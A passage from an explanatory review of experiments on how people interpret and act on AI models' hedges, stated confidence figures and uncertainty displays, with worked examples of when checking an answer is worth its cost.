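- Readers with thresholds between 75% and 90% stop acting on answers that weren't reliable enough for them, and gain up to 0.15.
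- Everyone else behaves as before.

The engraver, whose threshold is 80%, saves an average of £25 per date. But if the model were right 95% of the time, the hedge would harm every reader with a threshold between 70% and 90%, and the engraver would lose an average of £75 per date by checking. A hedge that lowers trust in every answer therefore helps only readers who trust the model too much.

The experiment also suggests that readers would make limited use of better hedges. Suppose the AI had hedged all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, and people had reacted to each answer as they did in the "I'm not sure" group. They would have got 92.2% right when the AI was right and 52.0% when it was wrong. That averages about 72%, and the corresponding average for people without the AI is 71%. A reader who knew that the AI hedged only its wrong answers could have got everything right by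 reversing those answers and accepting the rest.

### The gaps between people and models

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied hedges that do carry information. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers measured each model's confidence as the probability it assigned internally to its answer. Participants, who never saw that number, read the question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

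The researchers could then compare people's estimates with the model's internal probabilities for the same answers. The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC.

In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the models' ordinary wording. The table shows their results next to the models' own. The "matched wording" rows come from a second experiment, in which the explanations expressed different degrees of confidence.

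| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** | | | |
| Model's internal probability | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| People, ordinary wording | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| People, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **AUROC** | | | |
| Model's internal probability | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| People, ordinary wording | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| People, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

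With ordinary wording, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities did much better, so most of the information in those probabilities about the models' errors didn't reach the reader. The AUROCs for the probabilities come from older models but fall within the range that Yona and colleagues found in published tests.

The calibration gap was large for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, mainly because people overestimated how often these models were right. For GPT-4o mini it was only 0.024. The gap depends partly on which questions are used. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so two of the models got more hard questions than usual. GPT-3.5 got 55% of the selected questions right but 63% of the full set, and GPT-4o mini got 63% right but 85% of a larger sample. A reader who expected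 either model's usual accuracy would have been overconfident on the selected questions.

### Wording that follows the model's confidence

In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations in which the model said it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer. The researchers varied this wording independently of the model's internal probability. For all three models, people gave the highest estimates for "sure" and the lowest for "not sure".

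The researchers then simulated an assistant whose wording matches its confidence by keeping only the estimates for which the wording fit the model's internal probability. For GPT-3.5, they kept estimates for "not sure" answers when the probability was 65% or less, "sure" answers when it was above 75%, and "somewhat sure" answers when it was in between.

On the remaining estimates, people's calibration error was lower than with ordinary wording, and the discrimination gap shrank by about one-third to two-thirds. For GPT-4o mini, people's estimates were better calibrated than the model's own probabilities.

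The AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so more caution alone couldn't have raised it. Across all the estimates in the second experiment, including those where the wording didn't match the model's confidence, the average AUROC was only 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation. People therefore did better because the wording matched, so this is stronger evidence for informative hedges than the medical experiment.

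The results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649 instead of 0.694, still above the 0.589 for ordinary wording. Each participant also saw matched and unmatched wording mixed together, and might have trusted the hedges more, or less, if the wording had always matched the model's confidence. In a further experiment with 81 people and more varied phrases, matched wording gave similar AUROCs of 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.69 for PaLM 2.

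### Better beliefs without better answers

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answer after seeing the model's. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't make these choices more accurate, even though it helped people tell which of the model's answers were doubtful.

This seems to be because they had nothing better to replace a doubtful answer with. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. In the medical experiment, people who doubted an answer could search the internet, and their accuracy rose even though the hedges were random. How useful a hedge is depends on what the reader can do next. The engraver can call an archivist, so spotting doubtful dates could help him even though spotting doubtful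 answers didn't help people with a difficult exam.

Asking a model to express doubt can also change what it recommends. In one example from the second experiment, GPT-3.5 had chosen the right answer to a physics question, but when the prompt told it to explain briefly why it wasn't sure, it ended its explanation with a different, wrong answer. A company that asks a model to hedge needs to check that the answer stays the same.

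### Longer explanations and moderate wording

The second experiment also varied the length of the explanations. The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long ones, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 for the short ones. In a third version, the model gave only its answer and its confidence, in about nine words.

People trusted answers with long explanations most, those with short explanations less, and those with no explanation least. But the long explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data were about four times more likely if there was no real difference than if there was one. An assistant that explains its doubts at length may therefore weaken its hedge, because the extra text makes the answer more convincing.

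More detail also moved people's beliefs further in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 304 people. In one task, participants checked facts with an AI that was always right, although they didn't know this, so more persuasive wording brought them closer to the truth. In the medical experiment, half of the AI's answers were wrong, so wording that made people doubt it had an advantage. Which wording looks best therefore depends partly on how often researchers make the AI right.

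In the same experiment, a moderately confident tone changed people's beliefs more than a very confident or barely confident one. Xu, Song and Lee (2025) found a similar pattern in *Confronting verbalized uncertainty*. In their study, 156 people played Codenames, a game of guessing words from clues, with simulated advice from a language model. Advice that expressed medium uncertainty led to better performance, more trust and greater satisfaction than advice that expressed high or low uncertainty, whether or not the advice was accurate.

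This is hard to explain if players used the wording to judge how good the advice was, because confident wording should then have worked best with accurate advice and doubtful wording with inaccurate advice. Perhaps people find a moderate tone more credible, or pay more attention to it. If so, a mild hedge could make them more willing to accept a wrong answer. Steyvers and colleagues, however, found that people trusted "somewhat sure" answers less than "sure" ones for all three models. The tasks differ in too many ways to tell which pattern is more general, so a company would have to test its own wording on its own users.

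### Hedges and citations

A hedge may prompt readers to open the source behind an answer. Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, tested this with trivia questions in a pilot study presented at a workshop. Half of the chatbot's answers began with "I'm not sure". Of all the answers, half cited a source that supported them, and the rest had a working link to something unrelated. Participants could open the source before accepting or rejecting the answer, but they couldn't search elsewhere.

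Readers opened the source for 70% of the hedged answers and 30% of the unhedged ones. After opening it, they accepted 58% of the answers with a matching citation and 16% of those with an unrelated one. Overall, the hedge reduced acceptance from 63.3% to 56.7% when the citation matched and from 60.0% to 50.0% when it didn't. Sohn and colleagues interpret this as suggesting that hedges mainly discourage people from accepting poorly supported answers.

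The study had only six participants, with 60 answers in each of the four combinations of hedge and citation. The hedge reduced the number of accepted answers by four when citations matched and by six when they were unrelated, so the claim that it worked better with unrelated citations depends on a difference of two answers.

The reported rates are also hard to reconcile. If they are averages over all answers, then when participants didn't open the citation, they must have accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated citation but only about 62% of those with a matching one. Without opening the source, they had no obvious way to tell which citations matched.

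Half of the chatbot's answers were right and half were wrong, and the researchers intended this balance to hold across the four combinations of hedge and citation. If it did, neither the hedge nor the citation indicated whether an answer was right, and rejecting every answer with an unrelated citation would have been no more accurate than accepting every answer. The study measures how often people checked and accepted answers, but not whether their decisions improved. Its clearest finding is that the six participants opened more sources when the chatbot hedged.

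Researchers need to record such behaviour directly, because people's own reports can overstate it. Kim and colleagues asked participants in the medical experiment whether they had based their answers on reading the linked sources. Depending on the group, participants said they had done so for 64–72% of the questions, but they had clicked on a link for only 31–35%. Some may have counted reading the titles of the links. One participant reported trusting an answer if a link's title agreed with it.

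### One task stands for one set of stakes

When a yes-or-no task counts only right answers, a reader with no other evidence should accept the AI's answer if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. Better accuracy on such a task therefore helps someone with a threshold of 50%, but it may not help people with a different threshold.

Suppose readers take a model's plain answers to be 70% reliable and its hedged answers to be 25% reliable, but the hedged answers are actually right 40% of the time. With hedges, a reader whose threshold is 50% stops acting on these answers and gains 0.1 on each. A reader whose threshold is 30% also stops, but loses 0.1 on each. The hedges don't change what the quiz player or the engraver does, because the quiz player, with a threshold of 20%, still acts on these answers, and the engraver, with a threshold of 80%, wouldn't have acted on them anyway. In an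 experiment that counted right answers, the hedges would appear to help, although they benefit only one of these four readers and harm another.

Researchers could avoid this by asking people how likely each answer is to be right, as Steyvers and colleagues did, and then calculating what people would do at every threshold given those estimates. They would still have to assume that people act on the probabilities they report. Records of real conversations don't remove the need for this assumption. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out that such records show what users say next but reveal little about their private beliefs or later decisions.

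People may also treat an answer differently when money depends on getting it right. The participants in the medical experiment received $5 however well they did. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer and the AI's advice was usually wrong. Without a reward for accuracy, people with access to the AI hardly ever declined, and 27.5% of their answers were right, compared with 75.9% for people without it. When the researchers paid for accuracy, people relied on the AI less and overrode it more often. A hedge might therefore make less difference to an engraver, who already has £400 at stake on every date, than to someone who earns $5 whether the answer is right or wrong.

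## Experiments with confidence displays: whether people check answers and decide better

A model can hedge in its text, and an interface can also show confidence with a percentage or bar beside the text, or by colouring doubtful words. If the model wrote the figure, it is stated confidence in the strict sense, but often software calculates it from the probabilities the model assigned to its words. In some experiments with such displays, people could also check an answer before accepting or rejecting it.

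### Displayed percentages before language models

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested displayed confidence with a program that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The program was not a language model, and its confidence was a calculated probability that the researchers had found to be well calibrated. Each of 72 participants made 40 predictions, and after each one could keep it or switch to the program's. They earned 5 cents for a right final prediction and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. Half of them saw the program's confidence, shown as how often it was right on similar people, such as 8 times out of 10.

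Participants who saw the program's confidence switched to its prediction more often when the confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see it switched about equally often at every confidence level. The display therefore brought people's trust closer to the program's reliability, but it didn't make their final predictions more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because people and the program found the same cases hard. The program was right 75% of the time and people 65%, and people did worse at every level of its confidence. They mostly agreed with the program already when it was confident, and their own guesses were no better when it was unsure. A participant with no special insight into a case would have done best by always accepting the program's prediction, and no display could have improved on that. The average bonus of $1.16 implies that about 70% of final predictions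 were right, so participants lost about five percentage points of accuracy by sometimes overruling the program.

Results from that period varied by task. *When Should I Trust This?* cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues as evidence that showing people numerical confidence can improve their performance.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a user gets one point for a right answer to a yes-or-no question and nothing for a wrong one. The model's answer has probability p of being right. Accepting it earns p on average, and rejecting it, by giving the opposite answer, earns 1 − p. A check that always reveals the right answer but costs c earns 1 − c. Checking is the best of the three options when 1 − c is larger than both p and 1 − p, which means

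c < p < 1 − c.

If the user loses 0.2 points for each check, she should check answers with a 20–80% chance of being right, accept those above 80% and reverse those below 20%. If she loses 0.5 points or more, she should never check.

The upper end of this band is the engraver's threshold of 80% (1 − 1/5), since the archivist's £100 fee is a fifth of the £500 cost of a new plaque. His band has no lower end, because he can't find the right date by reversing a wrong one, and the archivist can give him the right date however low the model's confidence is.

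A model's stated confidence can make a user better off even if she checks fewer answers and makes more mistakes. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 answers are labelled "high" (90% right) and 40 are labelled "low" (40% right). Suppose they are yes-or-no answers, and she gains 1 point for each one she gets right and loses 0.2 points for each one she checks. Without the labels, every answer has a 70% chance of being right, so she checks them all, gets 100 right and ends with 80 points. With the labels, she checks only the 40 "low" answers, gets 94 right and ends with 86 points.

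If the model instead stated 95% confidence in every answer and she believed it, she would check nothing and get 70 points. Checking less can therefore help or hurt, depending on which answers people stop checking.

Real checks can also fail. If a check leads to the right answer with probability r, whether or not the model was right, it earns r − c and the band shrinks to

1 − (r − c) < p < r − c.

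In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people without the AI got 74% of the medical questions right, mostly by looking things up themselves. If users who check the AI's answers are also right 74% of the time, and the effort of checking is worth 5 percentage points of accuracy, they should check only answers with a 31–69% chance of being right. Below 31%, they would do better to choose the opposite answer to a yes-or-no question than to check.

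### Red marks that prompted a second search

Checking answers took little effort and was effective in an experiment by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), reported in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. They asked 120 people to compare three pairs of cars and choose the car in each pair with more cargo space for its length. Participants used a search tool built on GPT-3. For one group, the tool coloured a measurement red if GPT-3 had given its digits a probability of 50% or less, and green otherwise. A second group saw only the red marks, and a third saw no colours. The colours came from these internal probabilities, so they weren't stated confidence.

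The researchers designed the third comparison so that the first search often gave a wrong measurement, marked in red. They supplied the tool with the correct measurements for all other searches, so searching again usually gave the right one.

In the third comparison, 26% of people without colours made the right choice, compared with 58% of those with red and green marks and 53% of those with red marks alone. Most of the improvement came from people who searched again. Among people whose first search covered the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with colours asked a useful follow-up question in the third comparison, compared with 5 of 24 in the second, where the tool was right. Without colours, 2 of 19 did so in each comparison.

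The marks increased checking mainly where it was needed, and the extra checking was worthwhile because another search took little effort. But the researchers had chosen a wrong measurement to which GPT-3 gave a low probability. If the probability had been high, the tool would have coloured the measurement green for the first group, which might have discouraged checking.

Checking everything would have taken much longer. In a separate experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues compared a similar tool, without colours, with an ordinary search engine. People took 3.4 minutes per comparison with the search engine and 1.6 with the tool. On routine comparisons, people were about equally accurate with both. But on a comparison that the tool tended to get wrong, 93% chose correctly with the search engine and 47% with the tool.

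### One number, a diagram or marked words

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested how much detail a display should give. They gave 192 people in the United States, most of them with university degrees, eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with answers written by GPT-4o mini. Four of the answers were right. Participants could open links under each answer or search the web before deciding. Everyone saw the same text, but each of four equal groups saw a different display:

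- The first group saw no uncertainty.
- The second saw a bar with one figure for the whole answer, such as "Uncertainty: 87%". The model had supplied the figure when asked, so this is stated confidence, expressed as doubt.
- The third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty figure for each. These figures also came from the model's own statements, but the researchers adjusted them with a calibration method.
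- The fourth saw uncertain words marked in red. The researchers calculated this uncertainty from the probability the model gave each word as it wrote, so it isn't stated confidence.

| | No uncertainty | Whole answer | Each argument | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer is right | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Final answer agrees with the AI's | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| – when the AI is right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
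| – when the AI is wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Opened a link | 55.7% | no clear change | 31.8% | no clear change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | no clear change | 24.7% | no clear change |
| Confidence in own final answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed people's accuracy. Marking words raised agreement with the AI by about six points, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the marks made people more willing to accept answers but didn't help them find errors. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the marks reassured people about particular words. Some participants called the marks "visual noise".

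This display and the one in the car experiment both used word probabilities, but the results were very different. The car display coloured only measurements, and the right choice depended on those measurements. A medical answer contains many words that don't affect whether it is a yes or a no, and a model can give a word a low probability because another word would have fitted equally well. The medical questions were also much harder to check.

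The single figure and the diagram both lowered people's confidence in their final answers. This isn't necessarily bad, since people who were shown no uncertainty information rated their confidence at 4.25 out of 5 but were right only about two-thirds of the time.

### A useful figure that people didn't use well

The single figure was more informative than people's decisions suggest. It showed 87%, 75%, 55% and 42% uncertainty for the four wrong answers, and 52%, 21% and 7% for three of the right ones. A user who took these figures at face value and checked only answers within the 31–69% band calculated above would reverse the answers at 87% and 75%, accept those at 21% and 7%, and check the other three. If 74% of her checks succeeded, she would get about 6.2 of the seven right on average, or 89%. The group that saw these figures got 62% of all eight questions right.

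This comparison was made in hindsight on only seven questions, and 74% may be too optimistic for them. Still, the group's behaviour suggests reasons for the shortfall. Some participants didn't understand where the figure came from and treated it as a general warning. One wrote that "at around 50%, I had to really dig", which is sensible, but a user who takes an uncertainty of 87% literally can simply reverse the answer.

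Second, checking often didn't produce the right answer. People in this group reported searching the web for 51% of the AI's wrong answers and 40% of its right ones, yet they still agreed with more than half of the wrong answers. One participant (the researchers don't specify the group) described checking carefully and being very confident, but got only half of the questions right.

### Was less checking a loss?

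People who saw the diagram opened links for 24 fewer answers per hundred than people who saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web for nearly ten fewer. They also reported relying on the AI more. Villavicencio and colleagues warn that people may have used the diagram instead of checking answers themselves.

People's accuracy was 1.1 percentage points lower with the diagram, so for every hundred questions they got about one fewer right and made about 33 fewer checks. By the calculation above, checking less was worthwhile for anyone who would rather skip a check than raise their chance of a right answer by about 3 percentage points. That probably includes someone settling a casual argument, but not someone deciding whether to take a drug.

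The searches people gave up were also mostly unnecessary. With the diagram, people ran a search for 34% of the questions the AI got wrong but only 16% of those it got right. People who saw no uncertainty searched for 34% of questions overall, at similar rates whether the AI was right or wrong.

This may not be a saving, for three reasons. The estimates of agreement, and so probably of accuracy, are uncertain by about five points in either direction. If the true loss were five points, avoiding a check would have to be worth at least 15% as much as a right answer for the reduction to be worthwhile. The paper's figures for links are also inconsistent, at 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones but 32% overall. And people with the diagram didn't finish significantly faster, so reading it may have taken as much time as the checks it replaced.

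Unlike the other displays, the diagram also contained arguments for and against each answer. People may have checked less because they had read those arguments rather than because of the uncertainty figures.

### Confidence labels and first impressions

The main experiment in *When Should I Trust This?* was far larger but measured only people's impressions. The researchers showed 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly a screenshot of one chatbot conversation. It concerned how to care for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the chatbot's response was either right or wrong. Some participants saw only the response. The others also saw one of these:

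- a "high" or "low" confidence label
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- icons for sources together with a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

The researchers assigned the confidence themselves and varied it independently of whether the response was right. It was therefore not a model's stated confidence or an estimate of accuracy, and participants couldn't have used it to find errors. They also had no decision to make and couldn't check the response, so the experiment provides no figures for agreement, link clicks or searches.

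Among participants who were shown a confidence level, those who saw high confidence rated the response's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those who saw low confidence rated it at 3.62. Correct responses were also rated at 3.77 and incorrect ones at 3.62. The arbitrary confidence level therefore changed ratings as much as a real error did, by only 0.15 points. The incorrect responses included advice to water a snake plant every day and a drug dose several times too high.

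People rated the medical responses as less accurate overall, but the difference in ratings between high and low confidence didn't vary significantly between topics. The researchers nevertheless write that confidence displays seemed to work less well for the medical question.

The researchers then told participants whether the response was right. After that, trust depended almost entirely on whether the response was correct, and the type of display no longer mattered. Averaged over right and wrong responses, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence.

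### How people decide what to check

For the same paper, the researchers surveyed 1,000 American users of AI chatbots. Almost 95% said they checked answers at least some of the time, most often by looking for more information online or reading the sources the chatbot gave. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common methods. When asked where it would be important to know that a chatbot was unsure, 79% chose health and 42% chose games and entertainment.

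But higher stakes don't always make confidence more useful. A mistake about health can be so harmful that checking an answer is a small burden by comparison. If that burden is less than a tenth of the harm, the user should check even an answer that is 90% likely to be right. If the model's confidence never rises above 90%, she can then use it only to decide which answers to reject without checking.

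The researchers also interviewed eight users aged 16 to 29. One said confidence could help decide "how much research I should put in myself", which is how the band works. Another assumed high confidence meant the chatbot had already verified its answer, so there was no need to check again. Others took a percentage to mean the share of the response that was accurate, or the share that came from the source.

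These misreadings can lead to worse decisions even if the figure is accurate. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and a reliable check deducts a tenth of a point. A user who understands "85% confident" as an 85% chance of being right should check the answer, for an average of 0.90 points. A user who thinks the chatbot has already verified the answer will accept it and average 0.85.

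## Repeated use: whether people learn what a model's confidence is worth

Most people in these experiments were new to the system and used it only briefly. Someone who uses the same assistant every week can compare its stated confidence with how its answers turn out. If she learns that the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right only 70% of the time, seeing its confidence can't make her decisions worse, and the company no longer needs to correct the number for her.

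### Learning to reread the numbers

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn what an AI system's confidence is worth over 50 rounds. In each round, the 200 participants watched a one-second animation of dots in two colours. They then saw which colour the system had picked as more numerous, along with its stated confidence, and judged whether it was right. They were told immediately whether their judgement was correct, and earned one cent if it was. The system was simulated and was right half of the time. The animation contained equal numbers of both colours, so the stated confidence was the only clue to whether the system was right.

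Each of four groups saw a different relationship between confidence and accuracy.

| Version | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

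By the end, people using the overconfident and underconfident versions were as good at judging the model's answers as people using the standard version. People using the overconfident version at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers. In the last ten rounds, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple formula:

log-odds of the believed probability = b + w × log-odds of the stated confidence.

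Here b is the person's general trust in the system and w is how strongly she responds to differences in its confidence. After each round, both change in proportion to how far the outcome was from what she expected. The fitted values suggest that people first took "50%" to mean about 65%. By the last round, people who used the overconfident version took "50%" to mean about 13%, and people who used the underconfident version took it to mean about 92%.

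The reversed version was much harder. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of its users still got no more than 60% of their judgements right, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Most of these users had stopped responding to the confidence figure but hadn't started to interpret it in reverse. Real models can present the same problem, as GPT-4o's wording did on arithmetic questions.

### Why real use is harder to learn from

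The simulated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99, compared with the 0.70–0.85 typical of language models on factual questions. In the overconfident version, about 95% of the answers marked "80%" were right, but only about a quarter of those marked "70%" were. A few rounds near the cut-off between these two levels were enough to find it. With a real model, a wrong answer at high confidence may be one of the errors users should expect even when the stated confidence is accurate.

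Participants also had to learn only one cut-off, the point above which an answer was more likely right than wrong, whereas the engraver needs the point above which answers are at least 80% likely to be right. He could detect a large exaggeration quickly. If a model's "95%" is right only 70% of the time, ten checked dates will contain three errors on average, and at least one with 97% probability. But to tell whether a label is right 75% or 85% of the time, with only a 5% chance of ending up on the wrong side of his threshold, he needs roughly 140 to 200 checked dates with that label.

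The engraver may never collect that many. The quiz player learns whether the answer was right after every question, but with her low threshold she seldom needs the confidence. The engraver finds out only if he pays the archivist or someone notices a mistake on a finished plaque. If he believes an exaggerated "95%", he doesn't call the archivist, so he misses evidence that could correct his trust. A more suspicious engraver who checks every date learns the model's track record in the process.

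What a user learns about a model's confidence can go out of date when the company replaces the model. In ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better calibrated than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A user who had learned to adjust the older model's confidence figures would probably adjust the newer model's too much.

### Trust after confident mistakes

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game to study what happens when a system's confidence suddenly misleads people. Each participant saw 60 questions with invented premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up. Each question came with a simulated system's answer and confidence. Participants judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, then learned the result.

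Normally, the system was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was 45–85% when it was right and 20–55% when it was wrong, so someone who accepted every answer above 45% and rejected the rest would judge about 91% of the answers correctly. People who saw only these normal answers came close to that accuracy.

For another group, the system got questions 11 to 15 all wrong while stating 70–100% confidence in each answer. These people bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the first group, and 78% of their judgements were correct, compared with 89%. A third group saw five right answers with only 10–40% confidence. Their bets fell less, but they earned only 4.2 cents per question afterwards, close to the 4.0 cents earned after the confident mistakes. People who saw no misleading confidence earned 5.2 cents.

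The researchers then varied the number of confident mistakes.

| Confident mistakes | Correct judgements, up to question 40 | Correct judgements, last 20 questions | Average bet, last 20 questions | Earnings from question 19 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 92% | 6.8¢ | 207¢ |
| 1 | 87% | 88% | 6.4¢ | 188¢ |
| 3 | 84% | 82% | 5.9¢ | 193¢ |
| 5 | 86% | 90% | 5.3¢ | 158¢ |
| 7 | 80% | 86% | 5.5¢ | 147¢ |
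| 9 | 72% | 84% | 5.8¢ | 118¢ |

A single mistake had no statistically significant effect on people's bets. People who had seen five mistakes eventually judged the answers almost as well as people who had seen none, but they still bet 1.5 cents less. By a rough calculation from these averages, the smaller bets account for about four-fifths of what they lost per question at that stage.

Wins and losses were equal in size, so participants trying to earn the most on average should have bet the full 10 cents whenever they thought their judgement was probably right. Their caution was understandable because they had no way of knowing that the mistakes wouldn't return. Too much caution is also a safer error than too little. An equally cautious engraver would check some dates he could have cast unchecked, missing some gains but doing no worse than if he checked every date.

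The distrust also spread to other subjects. When the confident mistakes were limited to either mathematics or trivia questions, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other. Real models' confidence is often much more informative in one subject than in another, so a user who has seen confident errors in one subject may ignore informative confidence figures in a different one.

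A person's betting history predicted their next bet better than the system's current confidence did. Predictions based only on current confidence were off by 2.9 cents on average, hardly better than the 3.2 cents from always predicting the same bet. Adding the person's history reduced the error to 2.0 cents. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of a system's answers also depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the system's stated confidence.

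### People become as confident as the AI

Working with an AI system may also change how confident people are in their own judgment. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict whether 120 individuals earned more than $50,000 a year and to rate their confidence in each prediction. Participants worked alone on the first 40, with an AI system on the next 40, and alone again on the last 40. The system was a conventional statistical classifier, not a language model. In the middle stage, it was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was 80.4%. People were right about 64% of the time without its help.

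Once people saw the system's confidence, their average confidence in their own predictions moved closer to it. In the last stage, when they worked without the system, their confidence was still closer to the system's than at the start, although they had become no more accurate. The system's role made no detectable difference, even when it made every final decision and people only watched. Feedback weakened the effect. Among participants who learned after each prediction whether they were right, the gap between their confidence and the system's didn't differ significantly between the first and last stages.

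Moving towards the system's confidence worsened calibration for 201 of the 270 people, because they were already overconfident but less confident than the system. It improved calibration for the 25 who were overconfident and more confident than the system. In the first stage, more accurate people were slightly more confident, but this link disappeared in the later stages. Everyone in the experiment worked with the AI, so practice could explain part of the change.

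The proof that confidence can't hurt an informed reader doesn't cover this effect, because it applies only to decisions about the model's answers. Suppose the engraver is right about 64% of the dates he remembers without help. If regular use of a confident model raised his confidence in his own memory above 80%, he would cast those plaques unchecked and lose an average of £80 on each. This could happen even if the model's figures were perfectly calibrated for its own answers.

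### An experiment with white blood cells

The same drift can help people if the system is less certain than they are. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, Hegeman, Trueblood and colleagues had 300 novices judge from images how likely each white blood cell was to be a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. The AI was a neural network that classifies images, not a language model, and it was 94% accurate.

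Participants first judged 100 cells and saw the true answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw the classifier's prediction after each, but not the truth. In the final phase they judged 180 cells and saw neither. Their chance of winning a $4 bonus depended on their Brier score in this phase.

All participants saw predictions from the same classifier, but each group of 100 saw them in a different form. One group saw the original probabilities, which were less extreme than the classifier's accuracy justified because the researchers had trained it on averaged human judgements. Another group saw recalibrated probabilities, which were at most 10% or at least 90% for more than four-fifths of the cells. A third group saw only the label "Blast" or "Non-Blast".

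| | Conservative | Recalibrated | Categories only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error of the display | 0.036 | 0.005 | – |
| People's calibration error, first phase | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.067 |
| Change by the final phase | −0.020 | no clear change | no clear change |
| People's accuracy, first phase | 70.3% | 69.2% | 67.3% |
| Change by the final phase (points) | +3.8 | +3.0 | +2.6 |

Calibration error, measured by the reliability term of the Brier score, fell only in the group that saw the conservative display, and that group's change was clearly different from the change in each of the other two. Accuracy rose by similar amounts in all three groups.

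Participants started out far too certain, with almost half of their judgements at 10% or below or at 90% or above. According to the fitted curve, when an average person in the conservative group said "90%", the cell was a blast about 68% of the time in the first phase and about 76% in the final phase. For someone with the engraver's stakes who acted on her own "90%", that change would reduce the average loss from about £60 to about £20.

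In the other two groups, people's calibration did not improve after a hundred rounds with the true answers and a hundred with the classifier. By contrast, people learned quickly in the dot experiment, where they had to find only one cut-off in a very clear signal.

### What the Blackwell test adds

People could have become better calibrated either by making all their judgements more cautious or by learning which cells were hard and becoming more cautious about just those. Only the second would have given them more information.

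To separate the two, the researchers replaced each person's stated probabilities with estimates of the actual probabilities they corresponded to. If someone's "90%" corresponded to 68%, it became 68%. A person who had only moved all her judgements towards 50% by a fixed rule would have the same corrected values as before. The researchers then checked whether the corrected judgements from the final phase were a mean-preserving spread of those from the first, which would make them at least as useful whatever the stakes.

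In all three groups, the final-phase curve was barely above the first-phase curve along its whole length. The gain was no larger for people who had seen probabilities than for those who had seen only categories. The classifier's curve was far above them all.

The researchers judged this from a graph, without a statistical test, and had not preregistered the comparison. A difference this small could be due to chance. Still, it is consistent with the preregistered measures, which also show no clear advantage for the conservative group in telling blasts from other cells. People who saw the conservative display seem to have learned to be cautious in general, but not which cells to be cautious about.

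That general caution helped because the novices were overconfident. An underconfident expert would probably become worse calibrated with the same display. The experiment covered only one visual task. Its final phase took place in the same session as the rest, so it doesn't show whether the caution lasts.

### Exaggeration can improve joint decisions

The display that teaches people best may not be the one that best helps them decide while the AI is present. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found an advantage in making advice look more confident than it was. Participants judged paintings, city photographs, sarcastic comments and people's incomes, then saw advice and could revise their answers. The "AI" advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, which was roughly calibrated and about 80% accurate.

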